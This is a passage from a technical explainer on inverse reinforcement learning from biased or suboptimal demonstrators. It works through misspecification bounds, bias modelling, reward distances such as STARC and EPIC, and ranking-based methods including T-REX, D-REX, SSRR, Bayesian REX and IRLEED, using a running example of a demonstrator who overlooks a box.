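average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that the log-probability of each action, plotted against a parameter, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again later. The billion-fold jump at θ = 0.001 breaks this condition, and so do some ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not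 between 4 and 6.

Both results can hold because the first is about the worst possible demonstrator for a given record, while the second is an average over the records a given demonstrator would produce and excludes demonstrators whose choices change abruptly.

An error within the bound can still lead the learner to a wrong choice. Suppose the observer of the overlooked box knows that boxes b and c are worth 1 and 0, and that a is worth between 0 and 3. The divergence between the real picks and noisy rationality is 0.33, and the constant c in the bound is 0.13, so the bound allows a squared error of about 5. (The theorem also requires the demonstrator's real policy to be log-concave, but with unlimited data the bound follows from the assumed model alone.) The actual error is 1.70, or 2.9 when squared, which is well within the bound but large enough to make the learner choose the wrong box.

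Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their bound is about 170. A divergence of 0.33 was enough to mislead the observer of the boxes, so a bound this large offers little reassurance.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when log-concavity should hold. Squared distance can also mislead, since (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are very close by that measure even though they point in opposite directions.

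The experiments were more encouraging, because in each case the reward error grew with the divergence, without sudden jumps. On three grids, the observer had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from simulated demonstrators who either underestimated a 30 per cent chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

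Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved their assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards this imitation model, their estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

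These tests suggest that better demonstrator models usually give better rewards, but each task had only one unknown number, which removes most of the ambiguity that shaping creates. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the human policy, which an observer can't do without knowing how people act under each reward.

### A bias can reveal more than perfect play

With a correct model of the demonstrator, an observer can learn from its oversights. Suppose a demonstrator overlooks box a in 60 per cent of trials but otherwise chooses perfectly. It takes a in 40 per cent of trials and b in the other 60 per cent. An observer who knows about the overlooking learns that a is best and that b is better than c. Someone watching a perfect demonstrator would learn only that a is best.

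Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea across many biases. They produced each one by changing a part of the Bellman equation:

- Noisy demonstrators replace the maximum over actions with a softer average.
- Optimists inflate the probability of good outcomes, and demonstrators with an illusion of control treat random outcomes as more predictable than they are.
- Loss-averse demonstrators give penalties more weight than gains.
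- Short-sighted demonstrators discount too heavily or plan only a few steps ahead.
- "Extremal" demonstrators care about the best moment of an experience and neglect its total.

Chan and colleagues simulated these demonstrators in 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions each. They gave the observer 64 candidate rewards, the exact bias, and up to 30 steps at a time, and scored it by the probability it assigned to the true reward. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational demonstrator.

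Their driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed and other goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer could learn almost nothing about the reward from watching it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when it valued speed highly, and merged otherwise. The observer's average log loss (lower is better) was 1.38 with the far-sighted driver, about the same as the 1.39 from assigning equal probability to all four rewards, and 0.69 with the short-sighted driver.

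The benefit depends on how the observer models the demonstrator. When the observer treated biased demonstrators as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In many cases, though, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or even confused one kind of short-sightedness with another, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

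The same is true of the boxes. An observer who knows that the demonstrator sometimes overlooks box a, but must guess how often, ranks box a first for any guess above 37 per cent. A guess of 50 per cent gives box a a reward of 1.44, which is inaccurate but still leads the learner to the right box.

Chan and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, because a real person's true reward is unknown and so can't be used to check the inferred one. They suggested training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that robots learn more from them, but didn't try it.

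### Modelling a particular bias

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built specific biases into the demonstrator model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), including a form of hyperbolic discounting. Sumeet Singh and colleagues later did the same for attitudes to risk. The usual approach is to treat the strength of the bias, k, as another unknown and infer it along with the reward:

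P(R, k | D) ∝ P(D | R, k) P(R) P(k)

Here D is the set of demonstrations, and P(D | R, k) comes from simulating a demonstrator with reward R and bias k. The observer no longer has to guess k but still has to choose the kind of bias.

One record of choices may not be enough to separate a demonstrator's rewards from its bias. Shares of 26.6, 53.7 and 19.7 per cent fit a demonstrator with rewards of (2, 1, 0) who overlooks a 60 per cent of the time, but they fit one with rewards of (0.30, 1, 0) who overlooks nothing equally well. If the observer knows the rewards are (2, 1, 0), the bias is easy to find. Noisy rationality predicts that the demonstrator will take a 66.5 per cent of the time. The demonstrator took it 26.6 per cent of the time, and the ratio of the two, 0.4, is how often the demonstrator noticed it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* also takes the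 reward as known when it estimates attention biases from sets of 80 simulated trajectories, and it leaves inferring both together for later work.

Even a correct bias model doesn't remove the older ambiguities. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

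### Fitting β to biased people

A simpler remedy is to keep noisy rationality and calibrate β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this on simulated people with biases. For each bias, it fitted β using four known rewards, with five demonstrations per reward. It then used five more demonstrations to infer a new reward from 1,000 candidates on a grid of coloured squares. It compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with an "oracle" given the exact bias.

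Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted and extremal demonstrators but not for optimistic ones. When the demonstrator was strongly optimistic, no combination of β and reward came close to reproducing the behaviour. Even where fitting β helped, the oracle often did much better.

The researchers also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Using a fitted β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for the route choices, which people made almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

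For the overlooked box, calibration with known rewards of (2, 1, 0) gives a β of about 0.10. Using that value doesn't correct the ranking, because the observer divides the log ratio of 0.70 by 0.10 and concludes that b is worth about 7 more than a. The low β does weaken the evidence from each misleading pick, since a pick of b now favours (1, 2, 0) over (2, 1, 0) by only 1.1 to 1, but over 1,000 picks that evidence still adds up to strong support for the wrong ranking.

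A low β also reduces the weight of good choices as well as bad ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies people's judgements of language-model answers, makes this criticism of methods that set one β for a whole situation. It instead adjusts β for each response, so that responses that avoid the bias keep their weight.

### Testing a learned reward

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) distinguish a reward that fits the data from one that fits the task. They define a task as a ranking of policies together with a set of acceptable ones. A reward is aligned with the task if it scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

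Suppose a policy for the boxes is acceptable if its true reward is at least 1.5 per pick. The fitted reward of (0.30, 1, 0) gives "always b" a score of 1 and "always a" a score of 0.30. It fits the data perfectly, but it ranks "always b", which is unacceptable, above "always a", which is the best policy.

#### Predict held-out behaviour

The easiest test is to fit the reward to some demonstrations and predict the rest. Poor predictions mean that the reward, the demonstrator model or both are wrong.

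A good prediction is much weaker evidence about the demonstrator model. Noisy rationality predicts the overlooker's future picks exactly, because two adjustable gaps between rewards can match any three choice shares. The test is harder to pass when the reward has few parameters and the task has many states, but it can still mislead. In the β experiments, noisy rationality fitted very short-sighted demonstrators, with a discount factor of 0.1, almost perfectly, but every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was true.

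#### Optimise the reward and inspect the result

The next test is to train a learner on the inferred reward and see what it does. A learner trained on (0.30, 1, 0) never opens box a. Someone who knows what is in the boxes would notice this immediately, even though the fitted model's predictions looked faultless.

If the experimenter can measure the true return, they can test the inferred reward by comparing the learner's return with the demonstrator's. A learner that fully optimises the correct reward can't earn less than the demonstrator on average. The learner here earns 1 and the demonstrator 1.07, so either the reward is wrong or the training failed. Beating the demonstrator doesn't prove that the reward is right, because a wrong reward may still be good enough to improve on poor demonstrations.

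#### Change the environment

An observer can also vary the options and check whether the fitted model still predicts the demonstrator. The table shows the results of removing one box at a time.

| Boxes on offer | Fitted model predicts | Demonstrator's picks |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | a 27%, b 54%, c 20% | a 27%, b 54%, c 20% |
| b and c | b 73%, c 27% | b 73%, c 27% |
| a and b | a 33%, b 67% | a 29%, b 71% |
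| a and c | a 57%, c 43% | a 35%, c 65% |

Removing *b* clearly exposes the model's error, whereas removing *a* reveals nothing because the error concerns only *a*. A change is useful if it alters the comparisons the observer is unsure about.

The failure doesn't show what is wrong, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem many combinations of reward and planner would still fit the whole table. But an observer who suspects that the demonstrator overlooks a at a fixed rate can now work out both unknowns. Let t be exp(r) for box a, with b and c at 1 and 0. Dividing a's share among all three boxes by its share against c alone cancels the overlooking rate:

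0.266 / 0.352 = (t + 1) / (t + e + 1)

This gives t = 7.4, so a is worth 2, and the overlooking rate comes out at 60 per cent.

Success in one new environment doesn't guarantee success in another. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify even small errors in a reward, so nobody can bound a learner's performance without knowing something about the environments where it will operate. The test environments should therefore resemble those.

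#### Compare with a reference reward

With simulated demonstrators or calibration tasks, the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure how far the inferred reward is from it. Two distance measures, EPIC and STARC, are unaffected by differences that come only from rescaling and shaping.

Skalse and Abate use STARC, which has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average, find the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
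2. Divide that reward by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when one is the reverse of the other.

For the boxes, the first step subtracts the average, which turns the true rewards into (1, 0, −1). Scaling then gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The same two steps turn the overlooked-box estimate of (0.30, 1, 0) into (−0.18, 0.78, −0.60). Half the distance between the two scaled vectors is 0.60. The corresponding figure is 0.19 for the demonstrator who overlooks box a only 30 per cent of the time, and 0 if the observer's only error is a wrong β.

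Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in 2021. It removes shaping from two rewards by averaging over chosen distributions of states and actions, then measures how well the results correlate. With equal weight on each box, it also gives 0.60. Unlike STARC, EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it can treat the two lottery-ticket rewards as different even though they have the same average. Skalse and Abate argue against using EPIC to analyse misspecification.

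A STARC distance applies to one environment and one discount factor. In the stay-or-switch example, the distance between the true reward and the version shaped with v = (0, 1) is 0 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, the distance is 1 because the shaped reward works as the exact reverse of the true one. The experimenter should calculate the distance for the conditions the learner will face.

An inferred reward that is more similar to the true one does not always produce a better learner. In the driving simulation, Chan and colleagues compared the true and inferred reward weights by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. When the drivers planned three steps ahead, the similarity was 0.999 and the learner's normalised return was 0.939. When they planned five steps ahead, the similarity fell to 0.940 but the return rose to 0.981.

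### Training against many rewards

If several rewards pass the available tests, a learner doesn't have to commit to one. Zhou and Li keep every reward under which the demonstrator does reasonably well, and look for a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. Their method, PAGAR, trains two policies. The "antagonist" learns to do as well as possible under the current reward, and the "protagonist" is the policy that the user will keep. The algorithm searches the candidate set for a reward that widens the antagonist's lead, and the protagonist trains to reduce that lead, with the aim of minimizing its worst-case regret.

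Zhou and Li proved that this produces an acceptable policy if the candidate set includes rewards aligned with the task, those rewards separate good policies from bad ones clearly enough, and some policy has low regret under every candidate. They expect these conditions to hold more often in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a target.

In the PAGAR experiments, an agent learned to cross small mazes from 10 expert demonstrations, and in some cases from one. It needed less practice with PAGAR than with GAIL or a GAIL variant. PAGAR also did better when the experts demonstrated in one maze and the agent learned in three different ones. In simulated robot tasks with fixed datasets, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised one robot's score from 81 to 93 but left another's at 108. The demonstrators were all skilled, so these results concern scarce data and changed environments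 more than biased demonstrators.

The approach can achieve little when the bias is strong, as the example of the overlooked box shows. If the candidates include every reward under which the demonstrator loses at most some fixed amount, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is the demonstrator's own mix of 26.6, 53.7 and 19.7 per cent. Any other policy takes some box more often than the demonstrator did, and loses more than the demonstrator if that box is the bad one. The learner therefore earns 1.07, compared with 1 from the fitted reward and a possible 2. To do better, it would have to exclude some of the candidates, but it has no basis for doing so from the picks.

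## Using information about how good each demonstration is

The demonstrator overlooked box a so often that the picks alone could not show the observer that a was better than box b, but a single judgement about quality can. Suppose the demonstrator records two sessions of ten picks. The first has four picks of a, four of b and two of c, and earns 12. The second has two of a, six of b and two of c, and earns 10. Over both sessions the demonstrator picks b 10 times and a 6 times, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that b is worth more. Then someone who saw what was in the boxes reports that the first session went better. The sessions differ only in that the first had two more picks of a and two fewer of b, so a must be worth more than b.

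Inferring a reward from ranked demonstrations requires no model of how the demonstrator chooses, but it does require information that the choices don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such information is necessary. It can be a ranking or a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses. Some methods try to avoid this requirement by estimating each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations.

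### Learning a reward from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned rankings into rewards with a method called T-REX. A neural network gives each state a reward, and r(τ) is the total over demonstration τ. T-REX takes the probability that someone ranks τ₂ above τ₁ to be

exp(r(τ₂)) / [exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))]

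The network learns by minimising the sum of −log of this probability over all ranked pairs. The probability follows the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, but describes the person ranking the demonstrations instead of the person giving them. With the true rewards, it gives an 88 per cent chance of ranking the 12-point session above the 10-point one. The ranker can make mistakes, mostly between demonstrations with similar total rewards, and the demonstrations can be bad in any way. Any pair with unequal ranks is also evidence against a reward of zero everywhere.

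Training is ordinary classification, with no planning inside the training loop and no record of the demonstrator's actions. For Atari video games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game. These form only 66 pairs, so for most games they sampled 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled each clip with the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some labels are wrong, since a bad demonstration can contain a good stretch. In each pair, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier than the other, which encouraged the network to assign higher reward to progress. They also hid the score and the number of lives left. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

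The demonstrators were partly trained game-playing programs. The table compares the best score from their 12 games with the average scores of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, and of T-REX with two sources of rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowdworkers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 221 | 253 |
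| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 0 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it was given the true rankings. Each game's result comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, so someone without access to that score might have ended up with a worse policy.

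The crowdworkers watched pairs of videos and said which player did better. Depending on the game, they agreed with the true ranking on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. These included Beam Rider, where agreement was only 63 per cent, but not Enduro, where 59 per cent was too low. In a separate test with a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated having about 15 per cent of pairs reversed.

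That robot had to travel as far as possible. The best demonstration in the strongest set covered 7.95 units, and T-REX reached 15.80, almost as far as an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX did much worse with a four-legged robot, covering only 7.3 units when the best demonstration covered 54.6, because the learned reward correlated weakly with the true one.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pac-Man (551 against 1,360). Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

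### Making the rankings automatically

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and old recordings often come without ranks. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a method called D-REX that makes its own:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level η, it takes a random action with probability η and otherwise follows the cloned policy.
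3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Train a reward with T-REX on these rankings, then train a policy on the reward.

D-REX assumes that the cloned policy does better than chance and that adding noise makes it worse. It therefore gives a positive reward to features that become rarer as noise increases and a negative reward to those that become more common.

D-REX, again judged by the best of three runs, beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The score rose from 59 to 95 in Breakout and from 188 to 973 for a simulated two-legged runner, but fell from 14 to −9.5 in Pong. In Q*bert, it rose from 850 to 22,544 because the policy exploited a known loophole in the game.

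D-REX can correct errors that resemble the noise it adds, but it treats a consistent error as a preference, as the boxes show. Suppose each demonstration is a single pick, and D-REX ranks the clone's picks above completely random ones. The reward that minimises T-REX's loss is then the log of each box's share of the clone's picks, plus a constant. For the demonstrator who overlooks box a 60 per cent of the time, this gives 0.30, 1 and 0, the same rewards that noisy rationality gave. D-REX therefore ranks b first, even though the assumption about noise holds here, because the clone earns 1.07 per pick and random picking earns 1.

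The assumption would also fail if the demonstrator overlooked a in more than about 68 per cent of trials, because it would then do worse than chance and noise would improve its performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise objects that noise may not steadily lower performance in more complex tasks. It adds that T-REX and D-REX train a policy on a fixed reward, which can be unreliable in states the demonstrations never reached.

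#### How much worse does noise make it?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a different fault in D-REX, which uses only the order of the noise levels. They proved that, with three runs, its loss always puts the middle run's return halfway between the other two. Runs with 0, 1 and 100 per cent noise therefore get the same learned returns as runs with 0, 50 and 100 per cent noise, although 1 per cent noise probably does almost no harm.

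Chen and colleagues measured how performance really falls in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, uses this curve in three steps. It first runs AIRL, the adversarial method that returns a reward, and uses AIRL's reward to score runs of AIRL's policy at many noise levels. It then fits the curve

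σ(η) = c / [1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))] + y₀

to those scores, which smooths out irregularities in AIRL's reward. Finally, it trains a new reward whose total over each run matches the curve, by minimising the average of (r(τ) − σ(η))². Chen and colleagues also added noise while training AIRL, so that its reward would be more accurate for noisy runs.

In three simulated robot tasks, SSRR's learned rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX's. SSRR's policies earned about three times as much reward as the average demonstration and nearly twice as much as D-REX's policies. For the policy tests, the researchers trained on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five poor demonstrations. Its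 successful strokes returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations did, and with more spin.

SSRR gets the shape of the decline right, but its scores still come from a reward that AIRL fitted to the flawed demonstrations. In the overlooked-box example, AIRL would also give b the highest reward, and fitting the curve would not correct that mistake.

### When extrapolation is justified

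A learner that beats the best demonstration has to trust the reward in situations that no demonstrator reached. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues proved that the learner will beat the demonstrator's average return if

demonstrator's regret > feature gap + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and the feature gap is the largest difference between the learner's and the optimal policy's discounted total of any one feature. The reward must be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, no feature gap and an error of 0.01, the demonstrator's return must be more than 2 units below the optimal policy's, out of at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With an error of 0.1, it must be more than 20 units below. Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided that the learned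 reward is accurate at every state, including those that appear in no demonstration.

Rankings help by ruling out rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and discards one side. Brown and colleagues calculated that random cuts halve the space each time, so about seven would remove 99 per cent of it. Real comparisons are rarely so varied. In the boxes example, D-REX's noise levels all differ in the same direction, towards b and away from a and c, so on average every pair of levels makes the same cut. The true reward and the fitted one are both on the side that remains.

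The greatest danger is that the learner will reward a feature that only correlates with quality in the demonstrations. Suppose the better demonstrators in the box task also worked faster, so that they opened more boxes in every higher-ranked session. A reward of 1 for opening any box would then fit all the rankings, and the learner would open boxes quickly, regardless of which ones.

#### A policy that does nothing

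Brown and colleagues produced a real case of this with Bayesian REX, their 2020 method for finding many rewards that fit a ranking. It uses T-REX's probability as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem:

P(R | rankings) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β r(τ₂)) / [exp(β r(τ₁)) + exp(β r(τ₂))]

The product runs over pairs in which τ₂ ranks above τ₁. Evaluating a reward requires only adding up its values over the demonstrations, without solving a planning problem. The researchers first trained a network to summarise each game screen as 64 features, then fixed the network and varied only the weights on those features. A laptop could sample 100,000 rewards in about five minutes, whereas the older Bayesian method needed more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics card for a single reward. Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested.

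Bayesian REX always did better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in small grid tasks with suboptimal but ranked demonstrations, but the latter did better when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

In the space-shooting game Beam Rider, players who survived longer also scored more. Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned rewards gave a small reward for every moment alive, so they tested a policy that never did anything. It survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped, and scored 0. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. A tiny error at each step had added up, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the theorem accounts for this accumulation.

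The spread of the sampled rewards revealed the problem. At the 5th percentile, the idle policy's predicted return was −1,557, while the good player's was 31.5. The sampled rewards assigned different values to long inactivity because no demonstration contained any.

A good policy can also have a low 5th percentile, because a low value signals missing evidence. In Breakout, where the player destroys bricks with a ball, a policy with an actual score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball had 1.0. The best of the 12 demonstrations had scored only 32, so the 66 comparisons between them gave no information about the upper rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each policy to the ranking, placing the strong policy above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them. With these two rankings of the learner's own behaviour, the 5th percentile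 rose to 289 for the strong policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

A policy can also score highly when its learned reward is inaccurate. T-REX's reward for Q*bert predicted true scores poorly, but the policy earned 32,346 points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which it had not seen in any demonstration. In Pong, T-REX's reward favoured long games without a clear winner. A comparison with an agent that got 1 point for every step tested whether D-REX was doing more than rewarding survival. D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

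### Labelled failures

Sorting demonstrations into successes and failures takes less work than ranking them. If 12 demonstrations are split into six successes and six failures, the labels provide 36 of the 66 pairwise comparisons in a full ranking, because every success ranks above every failure.

Some methods use the labels directly. According to the T-REX paper, Kyriacos Shiarlis and colleagues adapted maximum entropy fitting in 2016 so that the learner matches the feature totals of the successes and avoids those of the failures. Their method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. In 2011, Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard used only failures, which they sorted by hand into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. The target lies between the two groups, so a robot can find it without seeing a successful demonstration.

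Full rankings still contain more information. In the grid tests of Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues gave a competing Bayesian method labels for the best and worst demonstrations. The labels improved its results, but it still performed much worse than Bayesian REX.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the records show who gave each demonstration, an observer can try to infer who is skilled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* describes a method called IRLEED, which fits a separate behaviour model to each demonstrator i:

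πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Q(s, a; θ + bᵢ))

Q is the soft Q-value from maximum causal entropy, and θ is the vector of true reward weights that all the demonstrators share. The bias bᵢ describes how demonstrator i misjudges the reward, and the precision βᵢ describes how consistently they act on that judgement, so a demonstrator with high precision and a large bias reliably does the wrong thing.

IRLEED looks for the θ, biases and precisions that make all the demonstrations most probable. Let gᵢ be demonstrator i's actual feature totals minus the totals that the model predicts. The gradients are

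- for θ: the sum of βᵢ gᵢ over all demonstrators
- for bᵢ: βᵢ gᵢ
- for βᵢ: (θ + bᵢ)·gᵢ

Precise demonstrators therefore influence the shared reward more than erratic ones do. If a modeled demonstrator earns more than the real one under the reward the real one seems to pursue, the precision estimate βᵢ is too high and falls. The researchers tested IRLEED against comparable methods on simulated and human demonstrations and report that it worked well.

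The method has trouble separating θ from the biases, because adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every bᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The paper proves that the true weights maximise the likelihood but acknowledges that other weights do too. To choose among them, the observer needs another assumption, for example that biases are small and tend to cancel out.

If every β is 1 and the observer picks the θ that minimizes the total squared bias, that θ is the average of the rewards fitted to each demonstrator separately. With one demonstrator who overlooks box a and one who doesn't, the average of (0.30, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) is (1.15, 1, 0), so a gets a slightly higher reward than b. With two who overlook a and one who doesn't, the average is (0.87, 1, 0), so b gets the higher reward. Estimating skill works well when people make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake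 that most of them share.

### Bounds on how much each demonstrator loses

An observer can also start from the feasible reward set and remove every reward under which a demonstrator's regret would exceed a stated bound.

#### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assumed that the observer can watch an optimal expert and several weaker ones. A racing team, for instance, can watch professionals, test drivers and young drivers in training.

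An optimal expert alone leaves every reward of the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − ζ(s, a)

The terms in v are potential shaping. ζ(s, a) is the expected return an agent would lose by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the expert's own actions and can be any non-negative number for other actions, because observing the expert doesn't reveal how much worse they are.

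A weaker expert fills part of that gap. Its regret from any state equals the discounted sum of ζ over the actions it takes from then on, so a bound on regret also bounds that sum. Suppose a driver makes the same wrong move on one step in ten on average, the discount factor is 0.9 and the driver's regret is at most 0.5. The discounted number of such moves is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so ζ for that move is at most 0.5.

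An expert who always copies the optimal expert adds no information, because it never takes an action whose ζ is unknown. A bound so loose that every policy meets it also adds none. The most informative experts behave very differently from the optimal one but do nearly as well. Even these experts don't constrain v, so they don't remove the shaping that causes trouble when the environment changes. Poiani and colleagues found that estimating this smaller set of rewards takes more data than estimating the set for one expert.

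#### Doing without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, drop the optimal expert and rely on bounds alone. Let dₖ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and let εₖ be the stated bound. A reward is feasible if some function v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every s and a

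(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k

Any v that satisfies the top line is at least as high as the best achievable value in every state. Its average over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, is therefore at least the best possible return. If demonstrator k's return is within εₖ of this scaled average, its regret is at most εₖ. Conversely, if every demonstrator's regret is within its bound, V⋆ satisfies both lines. All the conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear program can handle them. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise shrinking every reward towards zero would satisfy any bound.

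In the overlooked-box example, a learner who knew a bound on only one demonstrator's loss could do no better than copy that demonstrator's mix of picks. Suppose a second demonstrator always takes a, and the learner knows only that this loses at most 0.5 per pick. Then no box can be worth more than a's value plus 0.5, so a learner who always takes a loses at most 0.5 per pick under any reward consistent with the bounds.

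Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set gives the new demonstrator a regret above the new bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but hard to meet. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 200 state-action pairs and the new one spends 30 per cent of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.3/200, or 0.0015, guarantees that the set shrinks.

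#### What the bounds can recover

When nobody has seen the optimal policy, Kim and colleagues ask what is the most that policy could lose under any reward left in the feasible set. If this maximum loss is zero, the policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

One theorem covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal, individually or as a mixture. The loss is at most the mixture's average bound plus the mixture's distance from the optimal policy, measured by how differently the two divide their time among state-action pairs. If one person does the first half of a job well and another does the second half well, a mixture of their behaviour may be closer to optimal than the behaviour of either person alone.

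The other theorem allows every demonstrator to be poor, provided that together they rule out every reward under which the task's optimal policy has a regret above δ. For each such wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose regret under a correct reward is within δ of its stated bound, and the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator must be at least as large under the wrong reward as under the correct one. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator then trails the optimal policy by at least its bound minus δ, and the optimal policy trails the best policy for that reward by more than δ. The demonstrator's regret is the sum of these gaps, so it exceeds the bound, which rules the wrong reward out. The optimal policy therefore has a regret of at most δ under every remaining reward. For any δ above zero, a finite number of demonstrators is enough if suitable ones exist.

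Both theorems require true bounds, and the second also requires them to be nearly exact. A bound that is too low can rule out the correct reward, and one that is far too high may rule out nothing.

Kim and colleagues constructed examples in which rival methods fail. In the example for maximum entropy, one good demonstrator favours the best action, many bad ones favour another, and the fitted reward favours the bad demonstrators' choice. The example for T-REX is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes box a, two nearly always take box b, and one always takes box c. The rankings place the first three demonstrators above the last but don't place the one who takes a above the two who mostly take b, so T-REX gives b all the reward. Kim and colleagues' method identifies a as best because the demonstrator who takes it has a bound of zero. With the two missing rankings, T-REX would also choose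 a.

#### Twenty shortcuts

A constant reward is always feasible. To avoid selecting one, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be worse, such as random behaviour. An observer can also rank the demonstrators and specify minimum margins between them. If Ann's return exceeds Bob's by at least 0.2 and Bob's exceeds Carol's by at least 0.3, the returns of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.5, which excludes a constant reward.

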